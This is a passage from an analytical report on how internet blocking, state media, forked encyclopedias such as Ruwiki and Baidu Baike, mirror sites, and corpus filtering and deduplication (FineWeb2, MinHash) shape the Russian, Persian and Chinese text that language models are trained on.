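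Iran was blocking about half of the 8,222 hosts that came from blog rankings and link-sharing sites. More than 90% of the hosts in each group still opened from the Netherlands. Rogers and colleagues could check posting dates for 2,986 of the blocked sites, and 1,835 of them (61%) had published something in the previous month.

Rogers and colleagues also looked for signs of self-censorship. They used a list of politically sensitive words compiled by nearly 20 bloggers whose blogs the state had blocked. They divided 235 of these words into fiery words such as "dictator", words that showed which side the author was on, and coded words that authors used to avoid attention. They then searched for the words on pages recommended by users of Balatarin, a popular Persian link-sharing site.

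Between the summers of 2009 and 2011, the count of fiery words rose by 81%, side-taking words by 70% and coded words by 47%. Fiery words grew faster than coded ones, the opposite of what one would expect if writers had become more careful. Critical language was also more common on the blocked sites. In the summer of 2011, 63% of recommended pages on blocked hosts contained at least one fiery word, compared with 48% of the other recommended pages.

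This is compatible with the Wikipedia result. A site that had halved its output would still count as active if it published once a month. Rogers and colleagues also started from sites that were in use or on recommendation lists in 2011, so a blogger who gave up in 2009 would probably not appear. Some of the bloggers may have lived abroad, where they risked less. A block may also motivate an activist to continue, whereas an encyclopedia volunteer mainly notices the smaller readership.

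More recent accounts from Iran are less encouraging. For OONI's *How Internet Censorship Impacts the Women’s Rights Movement in Iran*, the human rights organisation Miaan Group interviewed eight activists in December 2024. They said some creators of women's rights websites lost motivation or stopped because they had fewer readers and little feedback, much as Zhang and Zhu would predict. Some activists no longer shared their experiences because they feared for their security. Others said the restrictions made them more inventive.

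The interviewees also described the loss of older text. Material from the One Million Signatures campaign, which sought to reform laws that discriminate against women, disappeared or became inaccessible when activists could not move it to other platforms. A crawler may have saved some of these pages while they were online. Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, but they help explain how a block in Iran can remove a page from the web everywhere, as readers leave, the owner gives up, and eventually nobody maintains the site.

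The blocking was selective. OONI network tests between February 2024 and October 2025 confirmed blocks on 7 of 17 Persian women's rights sites and 5 of 25 international ones. The blocked Persian sites included the news outlet IranWire and Feminist School, which publishes essays and translations.

### Where Russian and Persian writing goes

The Iranian activists moved mainly to social media and encrypted messaging apps, even though Iran blocks many of these too. Their posts there were shorter and more interactive, and sometimes in foreign languages. Even the public posts are a poor replacement for their earlier writing in a Persian corpus, because filters may discard very short texts and posts in English add no Persian text.

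In Russia, Telegram's daily reach fell by 49.3% to 40.2 million people between January and May 2026, and WhatsApp's fell by 43% to 25.6 million, according to www1.ru's *Russians spend less time online* (2026). The daily reach of the state-backed messenger Max rose by 36.6% to 68.6 million. Telegram and WhatsApp together lost about 58 million daily users, and Max gained about 18 million. Someone who stopped using both apps counts twice in the loss, so the gap does not mean that 40 million people stopped sending messages.

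By July, Max was the largest messenger in Russia by monthly reach, with Telegram second, according to Vedomosti's *Max стал крупнейшим мессенджером по месячному охвату в России* (2026). But BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports that the audiences of Instagram and Discord, which were also blocked, grew in the same months that Telegram's halved. Many Russians evidently kept using VPNs for the services they cared about.

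Reach counts everyone who opens an app, including people who never write on it, so the number of posts is a better guide to writing. According to *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* (Сергеева, 2026), 91.1 million active authors published 1.42 billion messages on Russian social media in September 2026. Almost half of these, 692.4 million, were on the messaging services Max and Telegram, although the state had blocked Telegram five months earlier.

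The company behind these figures monitors public posts, so the figures would not include private chats. Many of the public posts may be of little use for training. The company's survey five years earlier (Brand Analytics, 2021) left out Telegram because spam bots wrote more than 30% of the public messages there. In November 2026, Sostav.ru's *Количество рекламных объявлений в «Максе» выросло вдвое* (2026) reported that advertising posts on Max had doubled while total posts had risen by a third, so advertising's share of posts had grown by about half.

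The people who write on Max also differ from those who built Telegram's channels. In February 2026, Max had just over 170,000 public channels, which let an account broadcast posts to its followers. Meduza's *Russia's national messenger was billed as a platform for the people* (2026) reports that the independent Russian outlet Agentstvo analysed nearly 169,000 of them and found that government agencies and public institutions had registered about 70% at the authorities' direction.

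A platform like this can raise W for state sources, because institutions that must open a channel must also post on it. The 70% is a share of channels, though, and a few busy private channels could publish more than thousands of official ones. It also predates the authorities' blocking of Telegram in April, and the mix may have changed since, as businesses followed their customers. VerKo (2026) reported in *После нескольких месяцев замедления* that by July, 56.5% of brands had moved to Max or expanded there without expanding on Telegram.

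Critics of the government have less reason than other users to move from Telegram to Max. *Мессенджер MAX как инфраструктурный медиапроект* (Дементьева, 2026) describes Max as a vertical, hierarchical system that selects its content creators. *The Great Russian Firewall*, a report from the Polish research institute OSW, describes the wider aim as a self-contained online ecosystem that also makes surveillance easier. Both descriptions suggest that people will post more cautiously on Max than they did on Telegram, but testing this directly would require comparing the same authors' posts on both services.

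It is also unclear how much of this writing a crawler can collect. Telegram lets people read many public channels in a browser without an account. Max channels have public web addresses too, and news sites such as Vedomosti and BFM.ru link to theirs. But if a page loads its posts only after the browser runs a program, Common Crawl may save a nearly empty page, because its crawler does not run such programs. A researcher could search Common Crawl's index by host to count the Telegram and Max pages from before and after April 2026, then open a sample to see whether they contain posts.

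If foreign corpora turn out to cover public Telegram channels well but not Max channels, the move to Max would remove both official and private writing from those corpora. This would partly work against the state, as geo-blocking government websites does. If crawlers can read both services equally well, the many official channels on Max would tilt the Russian text towards state sources.

### Baidu Baike in place of Wikipedia

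When a government blocks an encyclopedia, its readers look for another one. In China, most of them turned to Baidu Baike, which belongs to the search company Baidu. It had 16 million entries in 2019, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, according to *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021). By then, China had been blocking all of Chinese Wikipedia for four years.

An edit to Chinese Wikipedia appears immediately, and the editor can remain anonymous. Baidu Baike requires editors to register their real names and reviews each edit before publishing it. On pages about national leaders, political topics and the military, its rules allow only government media such as the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily* as sources. Some subjects have no page. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries for the "June Fourth Movement" (the protests of 1989) and Wu'erkaixi (one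 of the student leaders), the site automatically returned an error.

Researchers who built Chinese language software had begun to train it on Baidu Baike, perhaps because of its size. Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which represent the meaning of each word as a list of numbers, to test what difference this made. Their technique is now dated, because it gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas a current language model represents a word differently depending on its context. The older technique does have one advantage here, which is that no post-training changes the associations the embeddings take from the corpus.

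Yang and Roberts used embeddings that other researchers had trained with the same algorithm on each encyclopedia. Each word is a vector of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and falls as they diverge. For a word t, such as "election", the measure is

a(t) = average of cos(t, p) − average of cos(t, q)

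where p runs over a set of positive words and q over a set of negative ones. A higher value means that the corpus associates the word with better things. To compare the encyclopedias, Yang and Roberts averaged a(t) over all the words for a concept, subtracted the Wikipedia average from the Baidu Baike average and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

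For most concepts, the researchers started with a single term and took the 50 nearest words in each encyclopedia. Three native speakers then removed words that did not fit, such as "Japanese Diet" from the list for elections. For political dissidents and historical events, the researchers used the names themselves.

They measured each concept against two sets of positive and negative words. One set came from Communist Party propaganda, where the positive words were synonyms of stability and prosperity and the negative words were synonyms of chaos and decline. The other was a general Chinese dictionary of favourable and unfavourable words. In the table, a negative number means the concept had worse associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less.

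| Concept | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62* | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50* | −0.56* |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33* |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66* | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91* | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70* | 0.68* |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73* |
| The Communist Party | 1.05* | 1.39* |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27* |
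| People the Party praises | 0.59* | 1.17* |

The largest and most consistent differences concern the Party and the people it praises. Democracy also has clearly worse associations in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia on both sets of words. Baidu Baike links freedom more closely to chaos, but not to unfavourable words in general, so the result for freedom depends on which set is used. When Yang and Roberts compared Wikipedia with the *People's Daily* instead, most of the differences were in the same direction.

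Dissidents are an exception, scoring more favorably in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia when measured with general words. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about them for the algorithm to learn anything reliable. For two thirds of the 18 dissidents they searched for, Chinese Wikipedia had more pages linking to the person than Baidu Baike did, despite being 16 times smaller. Censorship had apparently left little text about dissidents, rather than hostile text.

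They next tested whether such differences affect a practical task. They labelled about 5,000 Chinese news headlines as positive, negative or neutral and used them to train programs to classify headlines by sentiment. The training headlines and labels were always the same, and only the embeddings differed. The test set had about 12,600 headlines from Google News, each containing one of the political words. The main results exclude the neutral headlines.

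The programs were about equally accurate with either set of embeddings, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that they made different mistakes. The best of the three types of program classified 82.8% of headlines correctly with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, the programs rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. A human and the simplest program with Wikipedia's embeddings rated it positive, but the same program with Baidu Baike's embeddings rated it negative.

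The effect was smaller in better programs. For headlines about freedom, the average difference in rating was −0.13 with the simplest program, −0.06 with the second and −0.04 with the best. For elections, it shrank from −0.11 with the simplest to −0.02 with the best, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Only the favourable treatment of people the Party praises stayed the same, at 0.06 with all three. A more capable program may therefore rely less on a bias in its embeddings, at least where the labelled examples contradict it.

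The two encyclopedias differ in their contributors as well as in censorship. Chinese Wikipedia's contributors are disproportionately from outside the mainland, partly because of the block. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of censorship, and consider Wikipedia the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike. The results are good evidence that the choice of encyclopedia affects what software learns about politics, but weaker evidence on how much of the difference comes from reviewers rejecting edits, editors censoring themselves, or who the editors are.

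An encyclopedia is only one part of a modern corpus, and in Chinese corpora, text scripted by the state can be far more common than Wikipedia articles.

### Ruwiki, an edited copy of Russian Wikipedia

Ruwiki, a Russian replacement for Wikipedia, opened in June 2023 with nearly two million articles, whereas Baidu Baike took many years to write. Ruwiki started as a fork, a separate version copied from Wikipedia, whose licence lets anyone copy and change its text. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the organisation that supports Wikipedia in Russia, founded Ruwiki and had its editors adapt the articles to Russian law. Russia was not blocking Wikipedia at the time, so the replacement came before any ban.

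Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, compared 1,925,452 articles between May and September 2023. They traced Ruwiki's latest version of each article back to the Wikipedia version it came from, so that later changes on Wikipedia would not count as Ruwiki's. Of these articles, 97.33% were unchanged copies and 0.92% were unavailable. Ruwiki's editors had changed the other 33,664, or 1.75%. Nearly half of those had changes only to things like formatting, references or tags, which leaves about 18,500 articles with different text.

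The changes were concentrated on Ukraine. Ruwiki's editors altered 77.5% of the articles about subjects connected with both Russia and Ukraine. They replaced "Donetsk Oblast", the Ukrainian name of a region that Russia partly occupies, with "Donetsk People's Republic". They removed references to the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, from 2,358 articles. They also added links to Russian government websites and removed links to Ukrainian ones.

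To sort the changes by topic, Trokhymovych and colleagues had an OpenAI language model summarise each edit, then grouped similar summaries. Edits that reassigned territory from Ukraine to Russia made up 24.2% of the total. Another 11.2% changed the words used for the war, for example by removing "invasion" and "war", and 8.2% altered information about sanctions.

Many of the other edits were less dramatic. Updates to templates and classifications made up 18.2% of edits, and the removal of cautionary notices for editors made up 10.4%. In another 5.3%, Ruwiki added standard legal notes to articles about medicines. The group for LGBT rights and history contained only 0.5% of edits, although some related changes, such as adult-content labels, were in other groups. The same language model also checked the grouping, and classified 78% of the edits as fitting their group at first and 92% after a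 correction. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

Ruwiki's editors made 53% of their edits roughly during weekday office hours, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia, and edited little at weekends. Paid staff would explain this pattern, but Russian Wikipedia's editors may also live in more time zones, which would spread their edits over more of the day.

### Why a nearly identical copy can matter

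An average over two million articles is a poor guide to any one subject. A model that learns about rivers, chemistry or French painters from Ruwiki would learn almost exactly what Wikipedia contains. But if it learns about towns in the Donetsk region there, it will usually learn Russia's version. If the corpus contained one copy of each encyclopedia and nothing else about a particular town, then by the formula for training error given earlier, the model would learn to put the town in Ukraine half the time and in Russia the other half.

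The changed articles made up 1.75% of the articles but attracted 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Page views do not affect what a crawler saves, but they suggest which subjects people want to know about, and people who use chatbots probably have similar interests. Russian Wikipedia's editors also disputed these articles more, reversing changes to them almost twice as often as changes to the articles that Ruwiki left alone.

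Deduplication could make the changed articles a larger share of what Ruwiki adds to a training corpus. If a developer keeps only one copy of each identical text, the 97% of Ruwiki that matches Wikipedia adds nothing, so Ruwiki would mainly contribute the roughly 18,500 rewritten articles and any new ones. A looser filter would also remove one of two articles that differ by only a sentence or two, and it might remove either the Wikipedia or the Ruwiki version.

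Quality filters do little to keep rewritten articles out of training data. A rewritten article keeps the structure, tone and most of the sentences of the original, so a filter that favors encyclopedic prose should score both versions about equally. A person checking Ruwiki articles at random would need to check about 100 to expect to find one with altered text.

The simplest way for Ruwiki to influence a model is for a developer to train on it instead of Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on it. Such a model would learn from Ruwiki's version of these articles but not Wikipedia's. A foreign developer is more likely to use both, along with Ukrainian and English accounts of the war, and the rewritten articles would then be a small part of the model's training text about the war.

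Trokhymovych and colleagues did not train a model on Ruwiki, so the size of the effect is unknown. They studied only Ruwiki's first months and left out articles that its editors wrote from scratch. Baidu Baike is an imperfect comparison because almost all of its text differs from Wikipedia's. A direct test would be to train the same small model twice, once with Wikipedia's version of the changed articles and once with Ruwiki's, and then ask both models about the places and events in those articles.

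## Mirrors, scraper sites and the filters that meet them

Ruwiki's founder copied Wikipedia to replace it. Other people copy web pages because readers can no longer open the originals, or because copied text attracts visitors and advertising money. A copied article can appear several times in a training corpus unless the developer removes the duplicates.

### Why blocking produces copies

Mirror sites have the clearest connection with blocking, because the people who make them usually say why they did so. In March 2015 Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, copied nine blocked news sites onto the servers of large cloud companies. It expected governments to hesitate before blocking servers that many businesses depend on. The nine included Grani.ru (blocked by Russia), Gooya News (blocked by Iran) and Mingjing News (blocked by China).

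Mirrors raise the chance that a crawler fetches the text. If it fetches each copy independently with probability F, it fetches at least one of n copies with probability 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. With F = 0.5, adding two mirrors to the original raises the chance from 50% to 87.5%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a new mirror has few inbound links and Common Crawl's crawler prioritizes well-linked hosts.

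The cause is less certain for scraper sites, some of which automatically republish posts from Telegram channels or Instagram accounts as ordinary web pages. A ban gives these sites a new audience, since people without a VPN can read the posts there. But TGStat, a Russian catalogue of Telegram channels, was already showing their posts when Russians could open Telegram freely. The claim that bans increased the number of such pages in Russian or Persian is therefore an inference. Counting the sites' pages in Common Crawl's index before and after a ban would test it. The answer matters most for Instagram, which shows most posts only to people who log in, so a scraper's page may be the only version of a Persian post that a crawler can save.

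Machine-translated copies of question-and-answer sites can appear without any blocking. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, licenses its text for copying and translation. Translated copies exist even in German, whose speakers can open the original freely. Blocking could make a Russian or Chinese copy more attractive, but language differences and advertising revenue are enough to explain why such copies exist.

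The best-documented Chinese-language spam advertises gambling and pornography, which are both illegal in mainland China. Sellers who can't advertise openly have a reason to put their phrases on other people's pages, where search engines will find them. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese news page in mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Most of the page was ordinary news, but one gambling phrase appeared 67 times, at the top and bottom.

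Spammers may also take over search terms that used to lead to blocked sites. If a blocked outlet disappears from search results, a page stuffed with its name faces less competition. This is plausible, but the mC4 example does not show it, because nobody knows what the spam displaced.

### What a URL blocklist catches

FineWeb2, a public corpus from Hugging Face, is useful for studying how filters treat a copied article, because its developers published their code and explained their choices. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to April 2024 into about 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. They tested their choices by training small models in nine languages, including Chinese and Russian. Persian was not among the nine, so its settings come from general formulas not tuned on Persian.

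The first filter checks only a page's address. Penedo and colleagues describe it as a blocklist for adult content and cite the method used for RefinedWeb, an earlier English corpus. RefinedWeb's developers took their list from the Université Toulouse Capitole, which sorts websites into categories so that schools and universities can block them.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses only some of the blacklist's categories. These cover about 4.5 million adult sites, much smaller numbers of phishing, dating, gambling and chat sites, and 909 file-hosting sites. Filtering with the full list could remove many mirrors. According to Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists*, it also has 132,325 entries for "redirector" sites, which people use to get around filtering, 5,672 for VPN sites and 4,574 for the press.

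A news mirror at its own new address would therefore get past RefinedWeb's blocklist, while a copy on one of the 909 file-hosting sites would not. FineWeb2 may be even more lenient, since Penedo and colleagues mention filtering out only adult content.

The list can also remove ordinary writing by mistake. When RefinedWeb's developers tried it on 832 million pages, it matched 0.73% of them. A significant part of the matches came from fewer than 100 harmless domains, including blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. The developers checked every address with more than 4,000 matches and took the harmless ones off the list, but a small blogging platform with fewer matches could have stayed on it. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports that the adult category also covers some social networks where users can post adult material. If dissidents write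 on such a network, a developer who applies the list strictly loses their posts too.

The gambling phrases on the Chinese news page would pass a URL filter, because the page has a news site's address. RefinedWeb's gambling category had only 1,365 entries anyway.

### Language detection

FineWeb2 next uses a program called GlotLID to identify each document's main language and give a confidence score. If the scores for a language have median M and standard deviation σ, the minimum score is

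threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, M − σ}}

The threshold is one standard deviation below the median, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. In the tests, a threshold above 0.8 worked best for Russian.

A faithful mirror should get about the same score as the original. A scraper's page may score lower if it surrounds a Russian post with English menus and advertisements. Machine translation into fluent Russian should pass easily, because the classifier identifies the language, not whether a person wrote the text.

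### How MinHash finds near-copies

A mirror is rarely identical to the original, since it may have a different heading or an extra notice about the block. FineWeb2 therefore uses a method called MinHash to find near-copies across all the documents in a language at once.

The program lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program has to separate the words first. The similarity s of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined.

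Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so the program applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability about s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and divides the results into b bands of r numbers each. It treats two documents as copies if all r numbers match in at least one band.

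All r numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ. The chance that no band agrees is (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so the program matches the documents with probability

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 hashes, the same settings as *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which introduced the English corpus FineWeb. Two documents with similarity s = 0.75 match in any given band with probability s⁸, about 0.100, and in at least one band with probability 1 − 0.900¹⁴, about 0.77. At s = 0.8, these probabilities are about 0.168 and 0.92. RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20, which separates copies from other documents more sharply but needs 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112.

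| Similarity s | Chance of a match, FineWeb2 | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.4% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.9% |

Similarity falls quickly when someone edits a text. Suppose an article has 1,004 words and therefore 1,000 five-word sequences, all different. If an editor replaces 30 words spread through the text, each replacement changes five sequences. The two versions then share 850 sequences out of 1,150, so s is 0.74. With 3% of its words changed, the edited version has about a 27% chance of not being matched to the original.

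An exact mirror will almost certainly match the original, and deduplication keeps only one copy. A Ruwiki article that differs from Wikipedia's version by a single place name will usually match too. RefinedWeb chose at random which copy to keep from each cluster of matches. If A matched B and B matched C, it put all three in one cluster, even if A and C were less alike. A machine translation shares almost no words with its original, so it never matches and counts as new text.

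Other developers keep more of the copies. When Hugging Face built FineWeb, it first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots together. This deleted more than 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, and the text that remained was worse for training than the text removed. The company then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl saved in 40 snapshots could appear 40 times in FineWeb. This favours sites that stay online at stable addresses over an outlet that closed two years after its government blocked it.

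*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a different compromise. Removing exact copies eliminated 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. The developers then divided these into 32 groups and ran MinHash separately within each, which removed another 24%. This step doesn't compare near-copies in different groups. If documents go into groups at random, two near-identical mirrors have only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same group. If 150 sites reprinted an article with small differences, about 32 copies would remain. A third step looks for repeated passages and could shorten some of those copies.

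Removing repeated passages can have the opposite effect. The RefinedWeb pipeline deleted every copy of any passage of at least 50 tokens that still appeared word for word in more than one document. If two exiled outlets quoted the same long statement from a prisoner in otherwise different articles, MinHash would keep both articles, but the next step would cut the statement from each.

### Quality filters after deduplication

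FineWeb2 applies its quality filters after removing duplicates. A document must contain at least two very common words in its language, which excludes pages of menus or gibberish. Other filters are based on features such as repeated words or the share of lines that end in punctuation.

Penedo and colleagues adjusted these rules for each language. For one group of rules, they set each threshold so that exactly 10% of the language's Wikipedia would fail, or used another reference corpus if the language had no Wikipedia. A scraper's copy of a Telegram post is therefore more likely to fail than a news agency report. A mirror of a newspaper should pass about as often as the newspaper itself.

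Penedo and colleagues set the repetition thresholds for each language from Common Crawl's own text in that language. If the English limit is n standard deviations from the English average, the limit in another language is n standard deviations from that language's average. A language whose web pages are full of repetitive spam therefore gets a more permissive limit. This could be true of Chinese, though Penedo and colleagues did not examine it.

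Even a good page-level filter can only keep or discard the whole news page from mC4, so it must either keep 67 repetitions of a gambling phrase or lose the article.

### Extra weight for duplicated documents

FineWeb2 keeps one document from each cluster of copies, but its developers also record how many documents the cluster contained, so that someone who trains a model can repeat the surviving one. They call this rehydration. Without it, copying would bring an article almost no advantage. They reason that people tend to copy useful pages, so a moderate number of copies may be a sign of quality.

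The introductory page for Hugging Face's *FineWeb 2* suggested simple weights based on how many copies a document has. A document without copies appears once, one from a cluster of two appears twice, and one from a cluster of three or four appears three times. Documents from clusters of 5 to 99 appear five times, and those from clusters of 100 to 999 appear eight times. Documents from clusters of 1,000 or more appear only once, on the assumption that such text is mostly junk. The following invented example compares news from an exiled outlet with news from a state agency.

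| Article | Copies crawled | After deduplication | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiled outlet, no mirrors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exiled outlet, two mirrors | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| State agency, on 150 sites | 150 | 1 | 8 |
| State agency, on 2,000 sites | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

Before deduplication, the state article on 150 sites outnumbers the exiled outlet's mirrored article by 50 to 1. After deduplication they are equal, and after reweighting the ratio is 8 to 3. Reweighting therefore restores a small part of the advantage that syndication gave the state agency. It also gives the mirrored article three times the weight of an article that nobody mirrored. The state article on 2,000 sites gets less weight than the mirrored one.

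Penedo and colleagues later replaced these fixed weights with ones calculated from the share of documents the quality filters removed at each cluster size. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, and every size with a removal rate above the overall average gets 1. The rest fall in between. On a linear scale, if the filters remove 50% of documents overall and 30% at the size with the lowest rate, a size where they remove 40% gets a weight of 5.5.

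In French, the filters removed the most text from documents with no copies or a great many. Most other languages checked had a similar pattern, though the number of copies at which the filters removed the least text varied. Moderately copied text therefore gains the most weight. A few mirrors could multiply the weight of a blocked outlet's article. A state text on thousands of sites might gain nothing, but one on a few dozen could gain as much as the mirrored article, or more.

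FineWeb2 combines 96 snapshots, so a large cluster could come from dozens of copies of one unchanged page rather than from many sites copying it. The weights may then favor outlets that keep their archives online. Sites that close after a ban would lose weight, as would government sites that start refusing foreign visitors.

Reweighting improved scores in the tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not measure bias. A developer could therefore choose the weights that give the best scores without noticing a change in how the model describes a government. This change is a prediction from the arithmetic above. Testing it would require training otherwise identical models with and without reweighting.

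### Spam in GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary

When a commercial developer keeps its corpus secret, the list of tokens its model uses can still give some clues about the corpus's contents. The developer usually builds this list with a program that starts with single bytes and counts neighbouring pairs in a large sample of text. The program merges the most frequent pair into a new token and repeats the process until the list is long enough. A whole phrase becomes a single token only if it is very common in the sample.

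Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Chinese speakers noticed that many of its longest Chinese tokens came from spam. Zeyi Yang reported in MIT Technology Review (*GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*) that only three of the 100 longest were common enough for everyday conversation. The rest were gambling or pornography terms.

Zhang and colleagues had six experts label the more than 1,600 Chinese tokens in this vocabulary that are longer than two characters. The experts classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 concerned gambling and 219 pornography, and most of the rest came from video sites or unofficial game servers, or were meaningless phrases. The abstract of their conference version gives the combined share for gambling and pornography as 23%, but the detailed counts in that version match those here and give about 41%. OpenAI was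 still using this vocabulary for GPT-5 in August 2025.

Chinese developers' vocabularies were much cleaner than OpenAI's. Zhang and colleagues trained a detection program on the experts' labels, and it found 48 polluted tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models (1.0% of the long Chinese tokens) and 17 in DeepSeek's (0.17%). So spam on the Chinese web does not have to end up in a model's vocabulary. OpenAI evidently did less to clean the Chinese text it used to build its vocabulary.

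The vocabulary is weaker evidence about the text that GPT-4o learned from. As *Problematic Tokens* (2024) points out, developers build the vocabulary separately from the model's training data. OpenAI could have built it from a dirty sample and then trained the model on cleaner text. GPT-4o's behaviour partly fits this explanation, since models often fail to repeat or explain tokens that were rare in their training data. GPT-4o could repeat 96% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54% of the polluted ones, and it correctly explained 88% of the normal tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones.

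Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that the spam was in the pretraining corpus but absent from later training. They observe that when someone enters a polluted token, the model tends to answer with related polluted tokens. A model trained on no text containing these tokens together would have no basis for associating them. This suggests that at least some spam was in the pretraining data, but it doesn't show how much.

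To estimate the amount, they used the order of the list. Common tokens generally get low numbers because the program creates them first. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

frequency = A × iᵝ

to open corpora, where i is a token's number and β is negative. They then multiplied each token's estimated frequency by its length in bytes to get its share of the text. On mC4, where they could check the answer, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The actual figure was 2.14%, so the method gave the right order of magnitude but overestimated by almost half.

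Zhang and colleagues estimated that web pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress, whose name is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, made up about 0.5% of the model's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate and built a new vocabulary, her name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. This supports the estimate for the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, but they acknowledge that they cannot check it against the training data.

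They also conclude that her name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello". That comparison is misleading. The greeting is token 188,633, so the curve gives the two nearly equal frequencies. Almost all of the difference comes from multiplying each frequency by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

None of this measures the effect of internet blocking. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) says that Hindi and Bengali tokens are cleaner than the Chinese ones because more of the text in those languages comes from news articles. Zhang and colleagues mention reports of a similar problem in Korean. South Korea has a free press but also blocks gambling and pornography sites, so bans on those businesses may explain the spam better than political censorship does. Careless data cleaning could explain why the spam reached the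 vocabulary in either Chinese or Korean.

The non-spam tokens include "socialism with Chinese characteristics" and "People's Republic of China". *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* treats them as a sign that much of GPT-4o's Chinese training text came from state-controlled media. The tokens show that official phrases were common in the text used to build the vocabulary. But they don't show who published that text, since private companies, commercial news sites and critics of the government use the same phrases.

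## State-coordinated media in training data

To measure how much official text a corpus contains, researchers have to compare the corpus with text they already know comes from the state. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this for Chinese in the first two of the six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They looked for state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it. If a commercial newspaper prints an article that the Communist Party's Publicity Department wrote, that article counts.

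### Why crawlers collect so much state text

The Chinese state produces a large amount of this text. In earlier work, some of the same researchers examined about 10 million articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. They estimated that 530,694, or about 5%, followed a script from a central state body. In a sample of 41,517 scripted articles from 46 newspapers, 6,499, or about 16%, used a script that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day.

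State outlets often make their articles free to read. Waight and colleagues suggest that this is partly because these outlets have not had the financial troubles of newspapers in democracies. Officials, companies and local organisations also repeat the outlets' stock phrases about the Party, which spreads them well beyond news sites. Deduplication does not remove these phrases because they appear in many documents that are otherwise different.

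Crawlers often have less access to independent outlets than to state-coordinated media. A block can reduce independent outlets' readership and income, and those that rely on subscriptions may put their articles behind a paywall, which keeps some of the text from crawlers. The American think tank FDD (2026) describes a similar imbalance in the pages that chatbots find through live search.

### News sites that refuse AI crawlers

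Many publishers also use robots.txt files to exclude AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones excluded at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The following shares of sites excluding CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, come from old copies of these files in the Internet Archive.

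| Date | Reputable sites refusing CCBot | Misinformation sites refusing CCBot |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 32.8% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| September 2024 | 42.9% | 1.1% |
| January 2025 | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |

At the May 2025 rates, CCBot could still read about 52% of the reputable sites and 97% of the misinformation sites. If every site had the same number of pages, these refusals would nearly double the ratio of misinformation to reputable pages in the crawl.

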